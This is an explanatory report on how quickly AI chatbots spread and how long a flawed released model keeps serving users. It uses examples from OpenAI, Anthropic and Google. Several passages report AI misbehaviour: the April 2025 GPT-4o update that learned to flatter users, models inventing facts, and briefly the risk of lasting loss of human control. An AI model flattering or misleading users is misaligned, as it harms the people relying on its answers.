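# How fast AI systems spread, and how quickly a flaw in a released model can cause harm at scale

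## What happens between the release of a flawed model and its repair

Large language models are computer programs that write text, software code and other material in response to requests in ordinary language. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies train the most widely used ones and offer them to the public as chatbots and to other businesses through programming interfaces. People have adopted them very quickly. OpenAI released its chatbot, ChatGPT, in November 2022, and *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that around 10% of the world's adults had adopted it by July 2025. In an interview on 2 November 2026, Adam Fry, who leads consumer products at OpenAI, said it had 1.2 billion weekly users, 200 million more than sixty days earlier, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (IT之家, 2026).

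When a developer releases a flawed model, people keep using it and the harm adds up until the developer repairs or removes it. A rough estimate of the total harm requires only a few quantities, but companies publish only some of them.

### One set of weights, many users

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, a very long list of numbers set during training. The weights stay fixed after release, even as people use the model. The provider copies them onto many chips in data centres and sends each request to an available copy. A person in Lagos and a person in Lima who open the same version of a chatbot are therefore using identical weights. If training has left that version with a tendency to invent drug doses, both of them are exposed to it, whereas a thousand doctors would rarely all make the same mistake.

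Two users of the same flawed model may not both encounter the flaw. The model's answer depends on the request, the earlier conversation and usually some randomness in word choice, so the flaw may appear in only one conversation out of thousands or millions. The share of interactions in which it appears is the failure rate.

Many people use AI models without opening a chatbot. A bank or a shop can build a model into its own service through an API, which lets its software send requests to the model and receive answers, and the customer may never learn which model is behind the service. In *The Work Now Within Reach* (September 2026), Sarah Friar of OpenAI wrote that the company's products reached 2.5 million businesses, and that every research advance improved ChatGPT, the programming tool Codex and the applications built on its API. A defect in a shared model can spread to products in the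 same way. People also encounter models in search engines and messaging services. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025) gives the examples of Google, which has put its Gemini model into Search, and Meta, which has put Meta AI into WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram.

### Where a flaw can lie

Some flaws are behaviours learned in training and stored in the model's weights. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company shapes a model after its basic training. The model first learns from a broad set of example answers. It then writes its own answers, reward signals score them on such things as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. If the combination of signals rewards the wrong behaviour, the model learns it, as happened with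 the April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users. A programmer cannot remove such behaviour by deleting a line of code. The developer can reduce it with new instructions, but to remove it has to train the model further or go back to an older version.

A flaw can also lie in the instructions a model is given. Providers usually start every conversation with a system prompt, a text hidden from the user that sets the model's tone, limits and tasks. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant, telling the model to keep the text between its actions to 25 words and its final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. Broader tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April, according to its report *An update on recent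 Claude Code quality reports*.

A missing safeguard is harder to see. Safeguards include the model's learned refusals and separate filters that check requests and answers, for instance to stop a model from helping somebody build a weapon. Ordinary users may not notice that one is missing, because the gap shows only when someone makes the dangerous request. Whether a developer finds the gap before launch depends on what it tests for. At OpenAI in the spring of 2025, the safety tests that could stop a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. Tests for invented facts and deception were used more to track progress, and no launch test measured flattery. OpenAI later promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release.

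Finally, a model with sound weights can give bad answers because of a fault in the serving system, the hardware and software that run the model and carry its output to the user. Anthropic offers its Claude models through its own API, Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, on several kinds of chip. In August and early September 2025, three separate bugs in its serving systems intermittently degraded the models' answers (Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025)). Another bug reached Claude Code on 26 March 2026. To save computing costs, Anthropic meant to clear the model's old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for more than an hour. Instead, the software cleared it again at every later turn, so the model kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its earlier steps. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools.

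The rule that all users of a version share its flaws therefore applies most strictly to trained behaviour. A serving fault may affect only one product, one type of chip or one kind of session. The Claude Code faults did not affect Anthropic's API. Each fault affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, so together they looked like a vague general decline.

### Detection, decision and withdrawal

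The time a flaw stays in service has three parts. Detection time runs from when the flaw enters service until the developer recognises it. Decision time runs from then until the developer or an authority decides to act. Withdrawal time runs from that decision until the flawed version no longer serves users.

Three problems with Claude Code in the spring of 2026 lasted between four and 34 days, for different reasons. On 4 March, Anthropic changed a default setting so that the model reasoned for less time before answering unless the user asked for more. Complaints came soon afterwards. Anthropic tried start-up notices and a more visible selector, but most users stayed with the default, and the company restored a higher one on 7 April, after 34 days. It spent much of that time weighing speed against quality, with the complaints already in hand. The caching bug lasted 15 days, largely because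 engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. The prompt line lasted four days, and Anthropic reverted it as soon as a test showed the damage.

The boundaries are less sharp in practice. A developer may receive complaints long before it accepts that they point to a fault. Anthropic began looking into reports about Claude Code in early March but could not at first tell them from the normal variation in user feedback, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes much the same difficulty with the previous year's faults. Detection time here ends when the developer recognises the flaw, which outsiders can often date only from the developer's own account. The end of withdrawal can also be unclear. Anthropic shipped the caching repair in a numbered version of Claude Code, and such a repair reaches users only when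 the program on their machines updates.

Some harm remains after a provider withdraws a flawed model. Restoring an older model does not help someone who has already acted on bad medical advice, and faulty code stays in a company's software until somebody finds and fixes it. Fortune (2026) reported that cybersecurity professionals had warned of potentially dangerous declines in the quality of Claude Code's output. If any of that code went into use, the April repairs did not correct it.

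### Counting the failures

A simple product gives the expected number of harmful events:

**expected harmful events = users × interactions per user per day × failure rate × days in service**

where days in service = detection time + decision time + withdrawal time.

Suppose a service the size of ChatGPT receives 2.5 billion messages a day, which is the product of the first two terms, and a flaw causes one harmful answer per million messages. That makes 2,500 harmful answers a day, or 10,000 if the flawed version serves everyone for four days. The one-in-a-million rate is an assumption for illustration; real rates depend on the flaw and on who is asking.

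The number of failures is proportional to the total time spent on detection, decision and withdrawal, so saving a day at any stage prevents the same number. Suppose the four days consist of two for detection, one for decision and one for withdrawal. Instant withdrawal would prevent 2,500 failures, and so would detecting the flaw a day earlier. A flaw with the same failure rate that stayed in ChatGPT for 34 days, as the reasoning setting did in Claude Code, would cause 85,000 failures.

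By mid-2025, when ChatGPT had over 700 million weekly users, people were sending it more than 2.5 billion messages a day, or roughly 29,000 a second (UNU's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*). That figure is now old. Maginative's *ChatGPT Nears 700 Million Weekly Users—and OpenAI Hits $12B in Revenue*, from August 2025, gives a company figure of over 3 billion daily messages, alongside a user count that included business and education accounts. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Reaches 1 Billion Users as the AI Economy Takes Shape*, a 2026 article, still used the July 2025 figure.

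Any estimate for late 2026 is hard to check. In mid-2025 the average weekly user sent about 3.6 messages a day. At that rate, 1.2 billion users would send about 4.3 billion messages a day, and the same flaw would cause about 4,300 failures a day, or 17,000 in four days. The true number may well be higher. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that, in a sample of accounts opened between October 2025 and May 2026, users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start. Epoch AI also noted that messages had grown faster than weekly users in the year to June 2025. But ChatGPT has been gaining users so fast that many of them must still be in their first few months, when people send fewer messages.

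Almost all of these numbers come from the company that runs the service. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan (with the same main title as the paper by Chatterji and colleagues), aims to reduce this dependence. OpenAI does not always explain how it counts. When it announced that ChatGPT handled about one search-like query for every five at Google, it did not say how it had compared the two, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* pointed out.

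Chat messages are also only part of the traffic. OpenAI's *Next phase of enterprise AI* reports that the company's APIs process more than 15 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) a minute. That is more than 21.6 trillion tokens a day. If the average request used 5,000 tokens, there would be about 4.3 billion requests a day, the same as the estimate for chat. If it used 50,000, as a long programming task easily can, there would be only about 430 million. Nobody outside the company can convert the token count into a number of interactions without knowing the average length.

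### Harm that the count misses

The product gives every failure the same weight. Ten thousand clumsy summaries matter less than ten answers that persuade someone not to see a doctor, so a serious estimate would use a separate rate for each level of severity. The product also assumes a constant number of users, but a new version usually spreads over hours or days and disappears just as gradually.

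An average also doesn't show which users bear the failures. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a four-week trial with 981 participants, people used ChatGPT for 5.32 minutes a day on average, but the lightest user spent about one minute and the heaviest nearly 28. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that participants in the top deciles for time spent socialised less, depended more on the chatbot emotionally and showed more problematic use. This is an association, and since participants chose how far to exceed the required five minutes a day, lonelier people may have used the chatbot more. Whether heavy use is a cause or a result of these problems, the people who encounter a flaw most often include many whom it can hurt most.

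A hypothetical example shows how strong the effect can be. Out of 100 users, 99 each send three messages a day, with one failure per million messages. The remaining user sends 60 a day, on subjects where the flaw causes failures ten times as often. The average is still only about 3.6 messages per user per day, but that one user experiences two thirds of all failures, and the overall rate is 2.5 failures per million messages. A developer who tested the model only on typical conversations would measure one failure per million and underestimate the overall rate by more than half.

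Failures can also cause further failures, for example when one program passes a wrong answer to another that builds on it. If each failure causes *r* others on average, and *r* is below one, the total is the original number divided by (1 − *r*). The 10,000 failures in the example become 20,000 if *r* is 0.5 and 100,000 if it is 0.9. If *r* is one or more, the expected total is infinite and the chain grows until something outside it stops it, which withdrawing the model may not be enough to do.

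### Small failures as a warning of large ones

These delays also matter because some researchers fear that AI could cause a catastrophe, such as mass deaths or a lasting loss of human control over AI systems. One hope is that a warning shot, a harmful event short of catastrophe, would alert people to the danger in time to act. For that to happen, the dangerous fault must first appear in a smaller form, and somebody must recognise it as a warning. But a fault might stay hidden until the stakes are high, and Anthropic's engineers had trouble telling even ordinary defects from noise. Even if both conditions hold, people would still have to detect the fault, decide what to do and withdraw the model before the larger failure occurs.

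Suppose a flaw causes a minor incident once in 10 million messages and a disastrous one once in 10 billion. At 2.5 billion messages a day, about 250 minor incidents occur daily from the start, which gives the developer ample warning. A disastrous incident occurs every four days on average. If the developer takes four days to notice the flaw, decide what to do and withdraw the model, there is a 63% chance that at least one disastrous incident happens first. If it takes two days, the chance is 39%.

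## How fast chatbots have spread compared with earlier technologies

ChatGPT reached more than a billion users less than four years after its release, and journalists and bank analysts have called it the fastest-growing consumer application in history. That is true on some measures but not others. Counts of sign-ups, counts of weekly users and surveys of a country's adults can give very different results for the same product.

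### ChatGPT's user numbers

The best-known figure for ChatGPT's growth is 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after its launch. Analysts at the Swiss bank UBS based this estimate partly on traffic estimates from Similarweb, a web analytics firm. Similarweb put the average at about 13 million unique visitors a day in January, more than double the December level, according to the Reuters story in the Cyprus Mail (2023). Similarweb extrapolates from data it obtains from third parties, so neither firm was using OpenAI's own records. Someone who opens the site on both a phone and an office computer can also count as two visitors.

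Figures of 13 million visitors a day and 100 million a month imply that the average user visited on about four days in January. Some had joined late in the month, but many must have visited only once or twice. Carr's *ChatGPT Tops 25 Million Daily Visits* gives Similarweb's estimate that traffic had grown by 3.4% a day over the previous month, fast enough to double every three weeks.

OpenAI later began publishing its own count of weekly users, a stricter measure than monthly users because someone who visits once a month isn't counted in most weeks. The company had about 400 million weekly users in February 2025 and 800 million that October, according to TNW's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). On 27 February 2026, it announced more than 900 million in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). Growth then slowed. OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion by the end of 2025,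 but The Information reported in July 2026 that it was only then getting close. On 31 July, the company announced that its models had more than one billion active users. The sentence CTV News quoted did not specify whether these were weekly or monthly users, or whether all of them used ChatGPT.

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users by 29 September, and *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) still gave a figure of about 1.2 billion in early December. The company took about five months to go from 900 million to a billion, gained another 200 million in roughly two months, and then reported no visible growth for two more, though the figures are rounded and would not show smaller changes. The autumn jump may be real, since students return to school and university in September. OpenAI may also have changed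 what it counts, because the September announcement refers to "our collective 1.2B weekly users", which could include people who use its other products.

### Comparison with social networks

Most claims of record speed compare how long different services took to reach 100 million users. The figures for Instagram and TikTok come from the app analytics firm Sensor Tower, as reported by Reuters, and the Facebook figure comes from ZDNET's *ChatGPT just became the fastest-growing 'app' of all time*.

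| Service | Time to 100 million | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | about 5 years | users |
| Instagram | 2.5 years | users |
| TikTok | about 9 months after its global launch | users |
| ChatGPT | about 2 months | estimated monthly users |
| Threads | 5 days | sign-ups |

ChatGPT held the record for only about six months. In July 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, launched Threads, a rival to Twitter, and its chief executive announced 100 million sign-ups after five days. Instagram had 2 billion users at the time. They could join Threads with their existing accounts and automatically follow the same people, according to CBS News' *Meta's Mark Zuckerberg says Threads has passed 100 million signups*.

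Many early Threads users did not stay. Sensor Tower estimated that daily users peaked at 44 million and had fallen by 82%, to about 8 million, at the end of July (CNN figures cited in *Threads traffic continues to spiral, now down 82%*, Morris, 2023). Similarweb estimated that daily users on Android phones fell from 49.3 million on 7 July to 10.3 million a month later (reprinted in Nieman Lab, 2023). Both firms found a steep drop, but Similarweb's peak for Android alone is higher than Sensor Tower's headline peak for the app. The UBS figure for ChatGPT rests on the same kind of estimate and could easily be off by as much. The number of people using Threads in its first week was a poor guide to the number using it in its fifth, although the app did recover, and by August 2025 Meta counted more than 400 million monthly users.

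The comparison also depends on the start date chosen. Facebook opened to students at one university in February 2004 and to the general public in September 2006. It reached 100 million users in August 2008, four and a half years after it launched but less than two years after most people could join. ChatGPT was open to the public in most countries from the start.

ChatGPT also launched into a much larger online population than Facebook did. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, estimates that about 1.5 billion people were online in 2008 and about 5.5 billion in 2024. Facebook's 100 million users in 2008 were therefore nearly 7% of everyone online. ChatGPT needed around 370 million users to reach the same share, and its weekly count passed that level in early 2025, a little over two years after launch. Facebook spread about as fast when measured by share of people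 online and counted from its opening to the public. In the summer of 2010, almost four years after that opening, it had 500 million monthly users, about a quarter of the 2 billion people then online. ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users after four years are about a fifth of the 6 billion people online today, and its monthly share must be somewhat higher.

The number of people a flaw can harm, though, depends on the absolute number of users, and by that measure ChatGPT has grown much faster. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* reports that Facebook took eight and a half years to reach a billion users. That count was of monthly users, and Facebook reached it in September 2012. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, according to TNW, after three years and seven months.

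### Surveys of the United States and Europe

Surveys can show what share of a population uses AI. User counts cannot, because each covers one company and the same person may appear in several. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (Bick, Blandin and Deming) reports results from a nationally representative online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64, run quarterly since August 2024. The share of respondents who used generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other material, rose from 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026. The last quarterly rise, of 3.9 percentage points, was narrowly the largest in the series, so adoption in the United States had not begun to level off.

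These percentages include very light users because the survey questions don't specify a period. Interviewers ask employed people whether they use generative AI for their job and whether they use it outside their job, and ask everyone else whether they use it. Someone who uses a chatbot every other month can truthfully answer yes. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, which brings together several American surveys, nearly 90% of users report using the tools every week, but only about a quarter use them every day. If 62% of working-age adults are users, roughly 55% of all working-age adults use generative AI weekly and 15% use it daily.

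Bick, Blandin and Deming compare the spread of AI with that of older technologies by counting from the year of each one's first mass-market product. They start the personal computer in 1981, when IBM released its PC, the internet in 1995, when it opened fully to commercial traffic, and generative AI in November 2022, with ChatGPT. Three years after those dates, about 20% of adults used a personal computer, about 30% used the internet and about 55% used generative AI. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) found that generative AI had spread at work about as fast as the PC did, so its lead in overall adoption comes largely from use outside work.

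Other starting dates are defensible. Home computers such as the Apple II were on sale in 1977, and counting from then makes the PC's spread look even slower. An earlier date for AI narrows its lead. OpenAI began selling access to its GPT-3 language model in June 2020, and other companies were soon building writing tools on it. Counted from then, generative AI took six years to reach 61.8% of working-age Americans. Six years after 1995, Pew Research Center surveys found about 55% of all American adults online. Few people over 65 used the internet then, so the share among working-age adults must have been higher, close to today's figure for AI. November 2022 is the better starting date for AI because GPT-3 was hardly a mass-market product, but much of AI's measured lead depends on that choice.

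European data allow a comparison that hardly depends on start dates. In 2025, 32.7% of people in the European Union aged 16 to 74 had used a generative AI tool in the previous three months, as had 63.8% of those aged 16 to 24. Watanabe (2026), in *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's*, matched each country's rate of AI use in 2025 to the year when a similar share of its people had used the internet. Austria's rate of 39.4% matched its internet use in 2003, and Greece's rate of 44.1% matched its internet use in 2010. If the public internet began in 1995, it took eight years to reach that level in Austria and fifteen in Greece, while AI took three. However, only 16 of the 35 countries had a match. In most of the others, including Germany, France and Sweden, internet use was already well above the 2025 level of AI use in the first year with suitable data.

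Watanabe, whose main interest was inequality, found that at a similar level of overall use, the median gap in use between people with high and low formal education was 28.6 points for AI and 56.4 points for the internet. When checks on a handful of countries account for changes in the population's education, the difference between these gaps shrinks to 10 or 11 points. The low-education group also includes many teenagers who have not finished school. Still, a smaller gap for AI fits with the fact that hardly anyone needed to buy a new machine to try a chatbot.

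### Microsoft's lower estimate

Microsoft's estimate of worldwide AI use looks surprisingly low beside OpenAI's user count. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) reports that 17.8% of people aged 15 to 64 used a generative AI product in the first quarter of 2026, up from 16.3% in the previous period. That is about 940 million of the roughly 5.3 billion people of that age. OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users of ChatGPT alone in the same quarter. Microsoft's figure should be much larger than OpenAI's because it covers a longer period and many more products, including Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek and Microsoft's own Copilot.

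The method probably explains most of the difference. Microsoft directly observes visits to AI sites mainly on Windows desktops and tablets, then scales the result up to account for phones, other kinds of computer and the share of each country's people who are online. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) describes several steps that could lower the total. Microsoft leaves out people with less than 90 minutes of observed activity of any kind in a month. It tracks 19 AI services, not including Doubao, one of the most popular chatbots in China. If people use AI on their phones more than their desktop behaviour suggests, the scaling will miss them as well. OpenAI's count may be too high, since one person can hold both a private and a work account, and the count includes some people over 64.

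US survey data provide a rough check on Microsoft's figures. Microsoft estimates that 31.3% of working-age Americans used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, but 57.9% of respondents in the survey by Bick and colleagues reported using it. Part of the difference must come from the survey's broad question and from people who use AI too rarely to appear in Microsoft's data. If Microsoft missed users at the same rate everywhere, the true world figure would be about 33%, or 1.7 billion people. That is more an upper limit than an estimate, but a total well above a billion fits OpenAI's numbers better than 940 million does.

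Microsoft's data are more useful for comparing countries, because some of the errors cancel out. Use was highest in the United Arab Emirates, at 70.1%. It averaged 27.5% in what Microsoft calls the Global North and 15.4% in the Global South, and the gap had widened. OpenAI reports that weekly users have grown fastest since July 2023 in Africa, Asia and less developed countries. The two findings seem to conflict, but they can both be true because OpenAI measures growth relative to where each region started. If use rises from 1% to 5% in one country and from 10% to 25% in another, it has grown fivefold in the first and 2.5-fold in the second, yet the gap between them has widened from 9 to 20 percentage points.

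### Why chatbots spread so quickly

The IBM PC cost $1,565 in 1981 without a monitor or a disk drive, more than $5,000 in today's money. The internet required a computer and, for most homes, a modem and a monthly subscription. When ChatGPT appeared, more than 5 billion people already had a suitable device and an internet connection, so they only had to open a web page to use it.

Most of them have never paid for it either. OpenAI had more than 100 million paying subscribers in early December 2026, including business accounts, or about one in twelve of its weekly users. The company has to pay for the computing power behind each answer, so free access on this scale depends on subscribers and on investors, who committed $110 billion to OpenAI in February 2026. Google and Meta did not even have to attract people to a new site, because they added their models to search and messaging services that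 already had large audiences.

A chatbot also has an advantage over a telephone or a social network because its usefulness doesn't depend on how many other people use it. Language was a barrier at first but has become less of one. Microsoft attributes part of the recent growth in South Korea, Thailand and Japan to models that handle Asian languages better, and more than half of ChatGPT's active users now write mainly in a language other than English.

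All of this makes a chatbot as easy to stop using as to start. Someone who dislikes a free website can leave it and lose nothing, unlike someone who had spent a month's wages on a computer and so had a reason to keep using it. Threads lost most of its daily users within weeks for this reason. ChatGPT's weekly users kept growing, which is better evidence of adoption than how fast it grew in its first two months.

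Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) covers the spread of 15 technologies across 166 countries over two centuries, from steamships and railways to mobile phones and the internet. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. By comparison, ChatGPT launched four years ago. The lag was shorter for newer technologies, so a product released in most of the world on the same day continues a long trend and brings the lag close to zero.

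Comin and Martí Mestieri later distinguished when a technology arrives in a country from how much it is used there, in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018). Poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in arrival but falling further behind in use, and the widening gap in use accounted for much of the growing difference in incomes during the twentieth century. Neither study covers AI, but the figures for the Global North and South look like an early case of the same pattern, with chatbots available nearly everywhere but used about twice as much in richer countries.

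### Trying a tool and reorganising work around it

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think the adoption figures have misled people about how fast AI is changing the world. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they distinguish between the invention of new AI methods, the development of products that use them, adoption by individuals, and diffusion, the slower process in which organisations, laws and habits change to make full use of a technology. Their main example is electricity. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, when they rebuilt their factories around many small motors, rearranged production and retrained workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow a similar course, with diffusion slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because hospitals, banks and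 regulators have good reason to be careful.

They also dispute the comparison with the PC. An early version of the survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming found that about 40% of American adults used generative AI within two years, against 20% for PCs within three. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that this treats someone who occasionally asks a chatbot a question like someone who has bought an expensive computer and uses it for hours. They argued that AI might have spread more slowly than the PC if measured by hours of use.

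Data on working time partly support them. Bick and colleagues found that in late 2024, 27% of employed Americans had used generative AI for work in the previous week, but only 10% had used it every workday, and it assisted with between 1% and 7% of all working hours. That is little for a technology that 45% of working-age adults used in some way. But the objection lacks a matching figure for the PC in the early 1980s, so it remains unclear which technology was used for more working hours.

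In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in the spring of 2025 and found that 63.5% had used generative AI, 51.8% had used it for work and 37.4% had used it in the previous week. The last group saved an average of 3.8% of their working time, but about half of them saved almost none. Time saved had almost no correlation with extra output (0.008). Suh and Oh conclude that workers mostly took the gain as easier days at work, and that firms would have to reorganise before it led to higher production. Workers estimated both their time saved and their extra output, and people don't judge their own output very reliably, so errors in their answers could hide a real connection. Even so, the finding is what Narayanan and Kapoor would predict for a tool that people have added to their old routines.

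Their critics reply that organisations may not control the pace of adoption. Scott Alexander, writing with the forecasters of the AI Futures Project in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), argued that individual professionals were already using chatbots in fields where Narayanan and Kapoor expected caution to hold AI back. A doctor can consult one on a phone long before the hospital has a policy. Informal users can therefore encounter a model's flaws on the day it is released, and may have no colleague or procedure to catch the mistake. Slow diffusion limits the economic benefits of AI and the number of systems that depend on it, but does little to protect people who use chatbots directly.

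Another reply is that companies would have little need to redesign their procedures for AI that could do a whole job. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted AI systems that would work like remote employees. A company could give such a system an account, instructions and a list of tasks, as it does with a new member of staff. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that new staff also need supervision, permissions and someone responsible for their errors, and that firms will be slower to arrange these for a machine.

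Programming is the best place to test the disagreement, since AI agents now carry out long tasks there with little help. OpenAI's Codex had 1.6 million weekly users in February 2026, more than three times as many as at the start of the year. Microsoft found that developers around the world uploaded code changes 78% more often in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. More uploads may not mean more useful software, but such a large increase in one year is hard to explain if programmers were only trying the tools out. It came just over three years after ChatGPT's release, whereas factories took decades to reorganise around the electric motor. Programming may be unusually favourable to fast adoption, because a developer can test code at once and easily undo a mistake. Company managers elsewhere expect much less. In surveys from May to July 2026, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab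 summarises, only 4% of firms on balance expected to go from using no AI to using some within three years.

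## How quickly a new version reaches existing users

ChatGPT took almost four years to gain 1.2 billion weekly users, but OpenAI can switch most of them to a new model within a day or two. The model runs in data centres, not on users' phones, so OpenAI makes the switch by changing which model its software sends their messages to. Users don't have to download or agree to anything, and many won't notice.

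These changes are frequent. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, in the year after its launch in May 2024. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list five new or updated chat models between 10 February and 18 March 2026. Changes to a model's settings reach users in the same way. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking reasoned under two settings. It also mistakenly reduced the time for a third, Extended, which is meant for users who want more thorough answers, and restored it 25 days later.

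### Small tests and staged rollouts

Before a full release, a provider can run an A/B test, in which a small group of users gets the new version while everyone else keeps the old one. OpenAI compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. It doesn't say how many people take part, but a test on 1% of its current weekly users would involve 12 million people. The test protects everyone outside that group, but it mainly measures what users like, and the users who tested the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 liked it.

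In a staged rollout, the provider releases a new version to one group of users at a time and can stop if something goes wrong. OpenAI often starts with paying customers. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, GPT-6 began to reach ChatGPT's paid plans on 7 October 2026, and the free plan and the cheap Go plan the next day. OpenAI was more careful with dots, agents that keep working between a user's conversations. Their gradual rollout began on 29 September with adults on some of the more expensive plans, and at first excluded Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK.

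Each stage of a release has to last long enough for a fault to show. The April 2025 update began to reach users on a Thursday and had reached all of them by Friday, but OpenAI did not recognise the problem until Sunday, so giving paying users the update a day early would not have helped. The GPT-6 stages were also a weak test because paying users received GPT-6 Sol and free users received a different model, GPT-6 Luna. A flaw found only in Luna would not have appeared on the first day.

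Suppose a provider had released the flawed version from the earlier example, which gave one harmful answer per million messages, to only 5% of users for four days. It would have caused 500 harmful answers instead of 10,000. But the provider would also have had only 125 a day to notice, instead of 2,500, so it might have needed more time to find the flaw.

### The switch to GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and made it the default for everyone who signed in to ChatGPT (*Introducing GPT-5*, 2025). The company put ChatGPT's weekly users at nearly 700 million, up from 500 million across all OpenAI products in late March (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI removed older models without a notice period. According to the release notes quoted in Willison's *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (2025), eight models, including GPT-4o, would disappear from an account as soon as it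 received GPT-5, and old conversations would continue with the nearest GPT-5 equivalent.

The rollout took longer than OpenAI had planned. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI keeps GPT-4o active and doubles GPT-5 usage for some users* (2025) reports that more than 24 hours after the launch, its writer had GPT-5 on an iPhone but still had GPT-4o on a Mac and on the web. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the rollout "a massive change at big scale" and said that API traffic had about doubled in a day. By 9 August, all users on the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans had the new model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman responds to GPT-5 backlash, outlines next steps* (2025). Large organisations and universities were due to get it the next week. The switch therefore took about two days for most of the 700 million users, and its speed probably depended largely on computing capacity.

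GPT-5 combined a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router, which is software that chooses between them for each request. The router broke for part of launch day, and Altman said this made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". The fault didn't affect people whose accounts had not yet switched, so even an unplanned delay in a rollout can reduce exposure.

Most of the protest was about losing the older models. Some people had built work routines around them, and others had grown attached to GPT-4o's manner. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose author said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. On 8 August, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan, and on 12 August OpenAI returned it to the menu for all paying users. Altman admitted removing the old models so suddenly had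 been a mistake.

Free users did not get GPT-4o back. In February 2026, ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users and just over 50 million consumer subscribers, or about one subscriber for every 18 users, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* (2026). If the share was similar in August 2025, the great majority of users had no older version to return to. Businesses were better protected, because Team plan customers could keep using several older models for 60 days and the API still offered them. If GPT-5 had contained a dangerous flaw, most people could have avoided it only by leaving ChatGPT or waiting for OpenAI to act.

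The same switch can also deliver a fix. In tests designed to provoke flattery, GPT-5 reduced the share of flattering replies from 14.5% to less than 6%. Bringing GPT-4o back therefore gave the more flattering model to the people who had asked for it, some of whom depended on it emotionally. Platformer argued that AI companies should give users at least several months to move between models unless there is a risk of catastrophic harm, an exception that might not cover flattery.

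VentureBeat reported that Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal of GPT-4o. OpenAI (2026) gave 15 days' notice, announcing on 29 January that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. Only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That is about 900,000 people if the percentage refers to weekly users, and some of them protested again, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026). The small share also shows how much the default matters. Before GPT-5, many people had stayed with GPT-4o because it was the default, even though newer models were on the menu.

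### Adding AI to a product people already use

A company can also add a model to a product that people already use, as Meta did with WhatsApp and Microsoft with Word and Excel. The largest example is AI Overviews, the Gemini-written summaries that Google shows in its search results.

Volunteers had already tried the summaries through Search Labs, Google's programme for experimental features. On 14 May 2024, Google began showing them to everyone in the United States. Reid (2024), in *Generative AI in Search*, expected hundreds of millions of people to have access that week and more than a billion by the end of the year.

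Users soon shared absurd answers, including advice to eat rocks and to use glue to make cheese stick to pizza. About two weeks after the launch, Google explained the errors in *AI Overviews*. Hardly anyone had previously asked how many rocks to eat, and one of the few websites to discuss it belonged to a geological software company that had republished a satirical article. The glue advice came from a sarcastic post on a discussion forum. Google had tested the feature on typical queries and on a share of real search traffic, but such tests are unlikely to include questions that almost nobody asks. Many of the shared screenshots were fake, including some that appeared to show dangerous advice about smoking during pregnancy.

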